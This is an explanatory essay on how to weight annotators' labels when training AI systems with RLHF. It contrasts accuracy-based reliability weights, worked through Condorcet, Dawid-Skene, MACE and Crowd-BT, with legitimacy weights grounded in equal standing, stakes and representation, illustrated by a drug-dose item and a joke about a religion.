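# Reliability weights and legitimacy weights for annotator groups

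## Two reasons to give an annotator's label more weight

Reliability weights and legitimacy weights are two ways to decide how much each person's judgment counts when a company trains an AI system on many people's judgments. Designers give a person a reliability weight because her labels are likely to be correct, and a legitimacy weight because her interests or standing entitle her to a say in the outcome. A person can deserve either weight without the other.

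Annotators are people whom companies pay or invite to label, rate or compare the outputs of an AI system. An annotator may mark a comment as offensive, score an answer from 1 to 5, or read two answers and pick the better one. An annotator group is a set of annotators who share a background or an outlook and whose labels tend to differ from other people's in the same direction. Nurses or members of a religion could form such a group.

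### From a label to a trained model

A language model trained only on a very large body of text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Engineers turn it into an assistant with further training, and annotators' opinions enter mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Engineers first teach the model to follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

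The raw data are preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better. Companies ask for comparisons because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong. Annotators often mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which engineers commonly reduce to a winner and a loser before training.

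A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number for each answer. Engineers train it on preference pairs until the chosen answer tends to score higher than the rejected one. It can then score answers that no annotator saw, so a label on one joke also shifts the scores of similar jokes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Engineers train the language model directly on the pairs to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and they measure the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO uses the same labels, so the question of how much each annotator's labels should count still arises.

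Annotators no longer supply all of this material. In many pipelines another language model compares the answers, and in mathematics a program can often check them. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, machine-written text has largely replaced human writing as a source of example answers, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Automatic checks work best where an answer key exists, so a growing share of the questions left to people probably have none.

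### Where a weight can act

The crudest way to weight annotators is to choose who is recruited, who passes screening and who is dropped later, since anyone excluded has weight zero on every item. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists, among the designers' decisions, whether to drop an annotator who gives too many unexpected answers. Such exclusions are hard to notice afterwards because the finished dataset doesn't contain the labels that the excluded people would have given. Either reason for giving a label more weight can also determine who is admitted. A company might use a pharmacology test to select people who are likely to be right about drugs, or it might recruit believers and non-believers in proportion to their numbers because both have a claim to be heard.

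Designers can also apply weights when they combine several annotators' votes on the same item. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simple weighted alternative to majority rule, for a task with defined categories and right or wrong answers. Annotators vote "valid" or "reject", and the side with the greater total weight wins. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, which can rise to 2 for people who keep agreeing with the consensus, so an annotator with the maximum weight outvotes a newcomer.

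Instead of picking one winning answer, designers can use a soft label, which records the share of support for each answer. Three votes against two become 60 per cent and 40 per cent. Coyne thinks one winner is usually enough for an objective fact, but prefers percentages where the designers want to learn what a community thinks, because any division in the community is then part of the answer. A soft label shows the minority view, but the shares still depend on how much each vote counts, and counting everyone equally is also a choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision, that treats combining preferences as a normative design choice rather than a neutral step.

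Finally, engineers can weight a pair inside the training loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels and that training reduces. Doubling a pair's contribution to the loss has roughly the same effect as including the pair in the dataset twice. Lambert notes that DPO treats every pair alike by default. Some variants don't: for example, they assume that some percentage of the labels are wrong, or require a wider gap between the answers in some pairs than in others.

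If every pair gets equal weight, annotators who label more pairs get more weight. An annotator who labels 2,000 pairs supplies twenty times as much training signal as one who labels 100, even if nobody intended this. The same problem arises with prompts. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the engineers scaled down the pairs' weights to stop the longer rankings from dominating.

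### A drug dose and a joke

Suppose five annotators label two items. In the first, an assistant states the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the annotators judge whether the figure is correct. In the second, the assistant tells a joke about a religion, and they judge whether it is acceptable for the assistant to tell it.

Ana, one of the five, used to work as a pharmacist. On earlier dosage questions that were checked against a reference book, she was right 95% of the time, and each of the other four was right 60% of the time. This time Ana marks the figure as wrong and the other four mark it as correct. If the figure was equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone voted, Ana's label alone makes the odds 19 to 1 that it is wrong. The other four labels together would make the odds about 5 to 1 that it is correct, provided that the four make their mistakes independently.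 It is therefore more sensible to accept Ana's label than the majority's.

Ana's being usually right is a good reason to give her label more weight here because the question has a correct answer, the figure in the reference book, whatever the five annotators believe. The extra weight is justified because it brings the combined verdict closer to that figure, and it is no longer justified if her record slips. A stranger with the same record, equally independent of the other annotators, should get the same weight.

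Three of the five annotators label the joke "acceptable" and two label it "not acceptable", including Noor, who practises the religion. Someone proposes counting Noor's vote three times, which would turn three to two in favour into four to three against. The proposed reason is that the joke is about her and people like her, so if the assistant repeats it, she is harmed in a way the others are not. This reason doesn't depend on Noor judging jokes more accurately than Ana, and it would be just as strong if nobody had a record of her earlier labels. Whether it justifies extra weight, and how much, depends on what entitles a person to a say, which is a question more for political philosophy than for statistics.

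Neither reason applies to the other item. Noor may take the painkiller every day, which gives her a bigger stake in the dose than Ana has, but she still knows no more about it. Her stake gives her a reason to want the correct figure, and so to trust Ana. Ana's accuracy of 95 in 100 is likewise no reason to give her label on the joke more weight.

Real items are less clear-cut than this, partly because Noor may also know something the others don't, so both reasons can apply to the same item. She might recognise that the punchline mangles a prayer where the others hear only a pun. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can notice what outsiders miss, and applies it to harm, arguing that often only the people whom a decision will hurt can foresee how. That is a reason to expect Noor to be right about what the joke would do, and it supports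 a reliability weight.

The word "acceptable" also covers more than one question. A good survey could answer "Would most people in this community find the joke offensive?", and Coyne treats offensiveness as this kind of question, with annotators giving evidence about what the community thinks. An annotator who reads her neighbours well could then earn a reliability weight even if she personally finds the joke funny. "Should the assistant be able to tell this joke?" calls for a decision, which is where a legitimacy weight applies. Coyne calls the annotators' role in such a decision authority. In his account, designers have a reason to listen to evidence because of what the annotators say, and to authority because of who the annotators are.

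### Label noise and value disagreement

Two annotators may give different labels because of label noise, which means labels that do not express the annotator's considered judgment, through carelessness, misunderstanding or chance. Ben, another of the five, may have clicked "acceptable" on every item to finish by lunch. Annotators who aren't lazy can also produce noise. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of survey research on people who answer questions about which they have no opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and on people who form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

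Value disagreement occurs when people understand an item and pay attention to it but label it differently because they hold different values. Ana and Noor may both have read the joke twice and understood what it mocks. Ana cares more about the freedom to make fun of religion, and Noor cares more about respect for worship. More time or clearer instructions would not make their labels agree.

Some differences between annotators fall into neither of these two classes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists unclear guidelines and ambiguous text as sources of disagreement, alongside poor work and differing perspectives. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three may be attentive and consistent, and they may share the same values, but they are answering different questions.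 Weighting their labels would not make the question clearer, so the remedy is to write a better one.

According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), people who build datasets have traditionally assumed that each item has a single correct label and that disagreement is noise for aggregation to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues find a similar assumption in the standard RLHF pipeline, that combining annotators' votes when they disagree recovers the true signal. This assumption is reasonable for the dose. For the joke, taken as a question about what the assistant should do, it presupposes a single correct verdict, and Ana and Noor's disagreement gives no reason to believe in one.

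Lowering a weight has a different effect in each case. If the designers throw out Ben's careless click, the vote on the joke changes from 3–2 to 2–2, but they haven't discounted anyone's view, because Ben never expressed one. Throwing out Noor's label, however, would overrule her. Yet a careless label and a dissenting one can look identical in the dataset, where each is a single label that differs from the majority.

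### Using an accuracy score to settle whose values count

The recurring confusion in this subject is using an estimate of a person's accuracy to decide whose values count.

This mistake is easy to make because designers seldom have an answer key for every item, so they estimate accuracy from agreement with their own labels or with other annotators. Statistical noise models such as Dawid and Skene's do this in a more refined way, by estimating the correct answers and each annotator's accuracy together. Agreement is a fair stand-in for accuracy on doses, where people who know the answer tend to give the same one, but on jokes about religion it largely measures how far a person shares the majority's values. If Noor and others of her faith dissent on many such items, their estimated accuracy falls, and their votes count for less on the next joke without anyone having to argue that believers should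 have less say. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns about the misleading accuracy estimates, noting that traditional models can lead a practitioner to mistake high-quality annotators who disagree systematically for low-quality ones.

The mistake can also favour a minority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a way to decide whether a language model may replace human annotators. It includes an "annotator quality" score for cases where one annotator is an expert and another is less experienced. For subjective tasks, it suggests giving higher scores to more sensitive annotators or to those from minority demographics. This might well produce a fairer verdict on the joke. But if the designers use the same scores for the dosage items, some annotators will get extra influence over a drug dose because of their demographics.

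Accuracy scores do have proper uses on value questions. One is checking whether Ben read the joke. Another is when a company tells annotators to apply its own policy and doesn't claim that they represent anybody. Coyne calls this role extension, because the annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A label that departs from the policy is then an error, and a reliability weight can measure how well each person applies the policy. The company has decided that its own values count, and critics can dispute that decision openly. Coyne objects to mixing the roles. He argues that it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them from the pool for disagreeing with one another or with the designers.

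## How reliability weights are calculated

Ana's label on the painkiller dose got extra weight because somebody had checked her earlier answers against a reference book. The formula for calculating a weight from such a record developed from an eighteenth-century theorem about juries. Statisticians later worked out how to estimate the weights when nobody has checked any answers, as is the case for most designers.

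### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two verdicts by majority vote. It assumes that one verdict is correct, that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, and that each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) always makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

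If p is 0.6, three voters reach the correct verdict 65% of the time, five voters 68% and 101 voters about 98%. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the group less accurate. If p is 0.4, a group of 101 reaches the correct verdict only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter.

Independence is easy to lose in practice. If all 101 voters read the same misleading newspaper report, their verdicts are worth closer to one independent verdict than to 101 as evidence. The assumption that one verdict is correct matters even more, because p has no meaning without it.

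### The best weight for a voter of known accuracy

Condorcet's voters are all equally accurate, so their votes count equally. Because annotators differ in accuracy, their votes should have different weights, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a voter who is right with probability p whichever answer is true. Suppose she votes A. If A is true, the probability that she would vote this way was p, and if B is true, it was 1 − p. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). A second, independent voter for A multiplies them again by her own ratio, while a voter for B divides them by his. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the whole calculation becomes a weighted vote in which each person's vote counts for

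log(p/(1 − p)).

Answer A wins if its supporters' weights add up to more than those of B's supporters. If one answer was more likely before anyone voted, its total also includes the logarithm of its prior odds. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule gives a group its best chance of choosing correctly when errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman examined in 1984 what changes when errors are linked.

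With natural logarithms, the weights for four accuracies are as follows.

| Accuracy p | Effect of a vote on the odds, p/(1 − p) | Weight, log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 9 | 2.197 |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | × 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | × 0.67 | −0.405 |

One annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs five who each have an accuracy of 0.6, whose weights add up to about 2.03, but six would outweigh her. An annotator who is right half the time gets no weight because her votes carry no more information than coin tosses.

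The last weight is negative because, on a question with two answers, an annotator who is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B. Reversing all her labels would raise her accuracy to 0.6. This depends on there being only two answers. With four answers, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.4 is better than guessing. If her errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, her vote doubles the odds of the answer she picks against any other, and her weight is positive.

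For the painkiller, Ana's accuracy of 0.95 gives her a weight of 2.94, while the other four annotators have a combined weight of 1.62. The weighted vote therefore favors her verdict that the figure is wrong, with odds of 3.75 to 1, or a probability of 79%. That leaves a 21% chance that she is mistaken, so designers who can look up the dose should still do so.

These calculations treat p as exact, but people can only estimate it from an annotator's record. An annotator who got 80 of 100 checked items right may have an underlying accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%, so her weight could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.99. Estimates from short records are even less reliable. An annotator who got ten out of ten right would have an estimated p of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, and no number of colleagues could outvote her.

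Statisticians deal with this by adding imaginary answers to each annotator's record. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents software whose default settings are equivalent to adding about eight answers per annotator, 60% of them right. On a two-answer question, an annotator who got ten out of ten right then has an estimated accuracy of about 0.82 and a weight of 1.53.

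### Estimating the answers and the accuracies together

Correct labels would show designers which annotators to trust, but without an answer key, designers need to know which annotators to trust to find those labels. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) calls this a "circular problem."

The standard method for estimating reliability without known answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knows the true entry. In their example, which Pullin and colleagues reanalyse, five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings, none of them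 known to be correct.

Dawid and Skene assume that each patient has one true rating, called the latent truth, which nobody observes. They give each anaesthetist a confusion matrix, a table with a row for every true rating and a column for every rating the anaesthetist might give. Each entry is the probability that the anaesthetist gives the column's rating when the row's rating is true. An anaesthetist who tends to rate healthy patients one step too sick will have a large entry next to the diagonal in the row for healthy patients. A "healthy" rating from this anaesthetist is strong evidence that the patient is healthy, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

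Write π(k) for the share of items whose true answer is k, and θⱼ(k, l) for the entry in annotator j's matrix for true answer k and label l. If an item's true answer is k, the probability of the labels it received is the product of one entry from each annotator's matrix. Since nobody knows k, the model adds up the possibilities, each in proportion to how common it is:

P(labels on one item) = Σₖ π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, label given by j).

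Multiplying this quantity over all the items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under a particular set of matrices and shares. The aim is to find the matrices and shares that maximize the likelihood. Taking the product over annotators relies on Condorcet's independence assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error does not make another's more likely.

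No simple formula gives the maximum, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. The E-step (for "expectation") uses the current matrices and Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each answer is for each item. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through an example with two categories, where category 1 is the true one for 20% of items. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The third is the most accurate, and she says "2" for only 10% of the items that belong in category 1. Multiplying each category's frequency by the relevant matrix entries gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so category 1 has a probability of only 0.11 even though most of the annotators chose it. The rarity of category 1 explains part of this, but its probability would be only 0.34 even if the categories were equally common.

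The M-step (for "maximisation") uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices. To find how often an annotator says l when the truth is k, it divides the number of items she labelled l by the total number she labelled, weighting each item in both counts by the probability that its true answer is k. The new share for each answer is its average probability over all the items. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

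No round lowers the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a paper on a quicker variant, reports that the original algorithm's answers for one dataset had still not settled after 100 rounds, while the variant needed at most ten.

The first round needs an initial guess at the answers. *Fast Dawid-Skene* recommends starting from the majority vote and breaking ties at random. Giving every answer the same probability doesn't work, because each annotator then seems to use her labels in the same proportions whatever the true answer is. The rows of her matrix are identical, so her labels carry no information, and the next E-step returns the same equal probabilities.

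On a two-answer question, the labels alone can't show whether most annotators are right or reliably wrong. If every estimated answer is swapped for its opposite, and every good annotator is treated as reliably wrong, the observed labels are exactly as probable as before. Starting from the majority answer steers the algorithm towards the version in which most people are right, which is Condorcet's assumption that voters do better than a coin toss. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial.

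### One iteration by hand

Suppose Ana and Ben join three new annotators, Carl, Dina and Eva, to judge six statements about drug doses as correct (C) or wrong (W). Nobody consults the reference book. The table's last column gives the result of the iteration worked through below it.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eva | Majority | Probability of C after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
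| 1 | C | C | W | C | C | C, 4–1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | C | C | C | W | C | C, 4–1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | W | C | C | C | W | C, 3–2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | W | C | W | C | W | W, 3–2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | W | C | W | W | W | W, 4–1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | W | C | C | W | W | W, 3–2 | 0.20 |

The first guess is the majority vote, which makes statements 1 to 3 correct and 4 to 6 wrong. Each answer's share is therefore one half.

The next step is the M-step. Ana said C for two of the three statements guessed to be correct, and W for all three guessed to be wrong. With counts this small, raw shares would include zeros and ones, a problem that Pullin and colleagues also report in real data. To avoid this, we add one imaginary C and one imaginary W to each row of each matrix, so three out of three becomes four out of five.

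| Annotator | Says C when the answer is C | Says W when the answer is W |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Eva | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Carl, Dina | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ben clicked "correct" on everything. His matrix gives him a 0.8 probability of saying C whichever answer is true, so his labels multiply the odds by 0.8/0.8, which is 1, and have no effect, even if nobody notices he was careless. If a single reliability score is needed, averaging the two columns gives 0.7 for Ana and Eva, 0.6 for Carl and Dina, and 0.5 for Ben. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this average when applying the algorithm to preference pairs.

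Now the E-step, for statement 3. Taking the annotators in the order of the table:

- If the answer is C: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.02304.
- If the answer is W: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.04096.

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives W a probability of 0.64, although three of the five annotators said C. A second iteration raises this probability to about 0.80. As the estimated answer to statement 3 moves away from the one Carl and Dina gave, their scores fall, so their votes count for less on every statement, including statement 3.

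### Accuracy without an answer key

This calculation doesn't use the reference book. Ana and Eva scored highest because they gave the same six labels and agreed with the majority on five of them. If both had learned their doses from the same out-of-date leaflet, the table of labels and their scores would be the same.

In the M-step, an annotator scores well by agreeing with the current estimate of the answers, which is itself a weighted vote of the annotators. So without outside answers, an annotator's "accuracy" is her agreement with the weighted consensus. Dawid and Skene were careful to put the word "true" in quotation marks, as were Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, a study of ten anaesthetists and 200 patients on which Skene also worked.

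Wilson and colleagues also found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another. The people in such a cluster could be the most accurate, but they could just as easily share a habit, in which case their errors are not independent and the algorithm will overrate them. Passonneau and Carpenter describe annotators who marked names in a text and tended to miss the same difficult ones, so their agreement overstated their accuracy. They raise this as an objection to simple agreement scores, and their preferred model improves on those scores by estimating each person's particular errors. But the basic version of the model cannot detect an error that most of the good annotators share.

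Agreement can still be a sound guide to the truth. When careful people work independently on a question with a correct answer, their labels agree mainly because of that answer, while their errors vary. *BayesPath* (2026) offers a recent check on this, using a system for reading pathology slides. One component of the system names the tissue in several views of each slide. *BayesPath* used a modified version of the algorithm to estimate that component's confusions without any correct labels, then compared the estimates with the component's actual confusions. The estimates recovered the main misreadings, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

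Designers can also use outside answers for part of the data. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a design in which two language models classify code comments. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority to start from, so the researchers used 400 labels from human annotators to set the initial confusion matrices. The scores then depend partly on how well each model matches the human annotators, which is a good standard only if their labels are correct.

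The calculation is the same even when a question has no correct answer, so Noor's sincere dissent on jokes about religion could lower her score.

### Sincere or spam, and pairs of answers

Hovy and colleagues built a simpler model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), for paid online work, where some people click quickly through the items to earn more. In MACE, an annotator is sincere with probability θ for each label, in which case she gives the true label. Otherwise she is spamming and picks a label by a fixed personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, regardless of the item.

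An annotator's score θ is lower than her accuracy because her guesses are sometimes right. Someone with a θ of 0.6 who otherwise guesses evenly between two labels is right 80% of the time. MACE also has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when each person has labelled only a few items. With four labels, a confusion matrix has twelve free numbers per annotator and MACE has four.

The tradeoff is that MACE models annotators more crudely. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that sincere annotators make mistakes, but say they ignore this to concentrate on labels unrelated to the truth. MACE assumes that a sincere label always matches the truth, so it must treat any label that differs from the estimated answer as spam. It cannot represent an annotator who is reliably wrong, so it never reverses a vote as the negative weight does. It also cannot represent an annotator who sincerely disagrees, which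 *NUTMEG* addresses by estimating a separate truth for each group.

Both MACE and the original algorithm expect an annotator to put an item into a category. For comparisons, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed Crowd-BT, which ranks items such as documents or images from many people's choices between two at a time. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a score s and the probability that item X beats item Y is

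P(X beats Y) = e^s(X) / (e^s(X) + e^s(Y)).

If X scores one point more than Y, this probability is 0.73. Crowd-BT adds a number η for each annotator, the probability that she agrees with the true preference. The probability that she picks X is then

η × P(X beats Y) + (1 − η) × P(Y beats X).

For an annotator with an η of 0.9, this probability is 0.68 in the example. With an η of 0.5, it is always 0.5, whatever the scores are, so her choices have no effect on the ranking. With an η near 0, she tends to pick the worse item, and each of her choices counts in favor of the item she rejected. Chen and colleagues describe such people as malicious or poorly informed. They present this automatic correction as an advantage, which it is if a true ranking exists and she has it backwards.

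Fitting this model also means alternating between two estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with an η of 1 for everyone, which amounts to an unweighted count, then estimating the item scores, then the annotators' η values, and repeating. They justify this start by assuming that most annotators are good. Where that seems doubtful, they recommend testing each person on a handful of "gold" pairs that experts have answered. If no expert is available, they suggest treating a pair as gold when more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. A person's score on pairs chosen this way still measures agreement with the other annotators, because the answers come from a strong consensus.

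### A comparison with majority vote

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three existing sets of labels from paid online workers. Experts had labelled the same items, so the researchers could count how often each method found the right answer. Workers judged whether one piece of text follows from another in the first task, how two events are related in time in the second, and which sense of a word a sentence uses in the third.

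| Task | Items | Annotators | Majority vote: share correct | MACE: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How are two events related in time? | 462 | 76 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Which sense does a word have? | 177 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On the first task, weighting cut the number of wrong answers from about 80 to about 56, even though MACE used none of the experts' labels. On the second task, it cut the number by about five. The third task left almost no room for improvement, because nearly all the workers were right nearly all the time.

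MACE's results for individual workers were more impressive. Hovy and colleagues compared each worker's estimated trustworthiness with the share of items the worker had labelled correctly. With the better of two fitting methods, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's simple rate of agreement with the others. The other method did well on the first two tasks, but its correlation was only 0.44 on word senses.

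Weighting helps most when many annotators are unreliable. Hovy and colleagues also simulated pools of 20 annotators. Between zero and ten of them were right 95% of the time, and the rest guessed at random or always chose the same label. MACE reached high accuracy with fewer good annotators than majority vote needed. But when most of the pool was bad, the version of MACE with the best trust scores on real workers did worse than the other version, because its built-in assumptions about annotator behavior no longer held.

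## What justifies a legitimacy weight

Ana's record on checked questions gives her a weight of 2.94 on drug doses. A record like that couldn't settle how much Noor's vote should count when annotators decide whether an assistant may tell a joke about her religion, because that dispute is about her claim to a say. Political philosophers have long argued about such claims, mostly with elections in mind. They offer three main grounds for giving someone a say, which lead to different weights: equal standing, a stake in the outcome, and representing other people.

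### Equal standing

The simplest view is that everyone's opinion should count equally. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, a paper on deciding several public issues together, notes that many political theorists treat equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who starts from the judgment that all human beings have equal intrinsic worth.

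The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a fuller argument, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) summarise and then criticise in *Democracy and Proportionality*. Some matters are unavoidably collective, because everyone has to live with the same outcome. People have interests in these matters, and if those interests deserve equal consideration, each person should have equal power over the outcome.

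Equal standing implies a weight of 1 per annotator, not per label, so designers must give less weight to each label from someone who labels more pairs. Accuracy doesn't affect this weight, so Ben, who clicked "acceptable" on everything, has the same claim to a vote as Ana.

The principle of equal standing leaves open who belongs to the group of equals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey remark that every election so far has used unequal weights, since people outside the electorate get a weight of zero. Similarly, a company that gives its five annotators equal weight gives zero to everyone else in the world, including the other members of Noor's religion.

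Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that if fairness were the whole point of voting, a coin flip would do as well and take less effort, since everyone would equally have no influence over the outcome. Estlund thinks hardly anyone would accept this. He suggests that we want people's views to count partly because we expect those views to be somewhat better than a coin flip. Equal standing therefore helps explain why annotators should have equal votes, but not why a company should ask them at all.

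### Stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to replace equal power with power in proportion to people's stakes. A person's stake in a decision is how much her interests depend on which option is chosen, with "interests" meaning how well her life goes and not only her money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself create a stake. Under this principle, people whose interests a decision doesn't affect get no vote on it, and equal votes are right only where stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election.

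They argue that many existing practices already follow the principle. A town decides its local affairs, and an individual decides what to believe or where to live, because other people have little or no stake in those choices. They also argue that equal respect can count against equal votes. Equal votes can let people who have little at stake overrule people who stand to lose a great deal, and it is hard to see how that respects the losers.

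Their most exact argument is a theorem about weighted voting. Write Iᵢ(x) for how well person i's interests do under option x. The aim is to choose the option with the largest total of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all the people affected, where f is a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. When the choice is between x and y, person i's vote gets the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the weights for x add up to the total that people would gain from x instead of y, and the weights for y add up to the total that others would lose. Option x wins exactly when the gains are larger, so the weighted vote always picks the option with the greater total benefit.

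In the example of the joke about Noor's religion, suppose that allowing the joke benefits each of the three people who voted for it by 1 point, harms one opponent by 1 point and harms Noor by 3. Equal votes allow the joke by three to two, although the total harm of 4 points is larger than the total benefit of 3. If f leaves these numbers unchanged, weighting the votes by stakes rejects the joke by four to three. The earlier proposal to count Noor's vote three times is correct on these numbers, but it would be wrong if the joke harmed her by only 1 point.

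The function f matters when people start from different positions. If f is the square root, a person who falls from 4 points to 1 has a weight of 1, while a person who falls from 100 to 97 has a weight of about 0.15. Both lose three points, but the loss counts more than six times as much for the person who started with 4.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that designers who could measure stakes this precisely would still need a vote to learn which option people prefer. Designers may know that jokes about a religion matter a lot to its members without knowing whether the members would enjoy a particular joke or resent it. Measuring the stakes is a harder problem than explaining why a vote is needed.

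Nobody has a scale for comparing Noor's hurt with Ana's amusement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey present exact proportionality as a guideline, and say the important thing is for people with more at stake to have more power.

A stakes weight also has to be specific to each pair of options. Noor has a large stake when one answer mocks her faith and the other doesn't, but almost none when both answers are soup recipes. Crowd-BT's η, by contrast, is the same for an annotator across all pairs.

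A person's weight can also differ from her power to change the result. If Noor has three votes and the other four annotators have one each, she loses only when all four vote against her. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and Noor's vote decides the outcome in 14 of them. Each of the others decides it in only 2 of the 16 ways the rest can vote, so Noor has three times the weight of any other annotator but seven times the power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept such gaps, which shrink in large electorates. Soft labels avoid the problem because Noor's three votes contribute three sevenths of the total.

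In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a simpler version, in which a vote's weight depends only on how much the decision affects the voter. They illustrate it with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two. If the two less affected people always vote against the third, equal votes defeat all three proposals, and each person loses on the one she cares about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby conclude that weighting by stakes gives people more control over their own lives.

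They reject a rival scheme by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which would give each person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Applied to annotation, each person might get 100 points to spread over the items. Designers wouldn't have to measure anyone's stake, because annotators would reveal it by how they divided their points. But if the dataset contained many jokes about Noor's religion, she would have to spread her points thinly, while someone nobody jokes about could put all 100 on a single item.

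Goodin and Tanasoca worry that weighting by stakes would favour the rich, because decisions can affect more of their property. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that a gain in autonomy matters more to someone who has little. The reply is plausible, but it brings back some of the priority for the worse off that Angell and Huseby reject in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version of weighting by stakes.

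### Representation

Noor's stake comes from her religion, and millions of other believers may have the same stake. Giving her three votes doesn't consult any of them. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority merely because she is an annotator. She hasn't won an election, and the people the system will affect haven't consented to her deciding for them.

Coyne thinks a group of annotators can acquire authority if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound by it, even if only implicitly through how they set up the task. He compares such a group to a small legislature. People may recoil from the idea of one randomly chosen stranger having power over them, but a representative group is easier to accept.

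Real annotator pools rarely match the population, and statisticians correct for the mismatch with survey weights. Each member of a group gets the weight

share of the population ÷ share of the sample.

Suppose that believers in Noor's religion make up 10% of the population but only 20 of a company's 500 annotators, or 4%. Each believer gets a weight of 10/4, or 2.5, and everyone else gets 90/96, or about 0.94. If 80% of the believers and 30% of the others object to a joke, the share of annotators who object is 32% without the weights and 35% with them.

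The correction is small because believers are still a minority even after the designers count them properly. Representation gives Noor's group its fair share of the votes, but a group with 10% of the votes usually loses when it disagrees with the rest. A stakes weight could change the verdict on the same joke.

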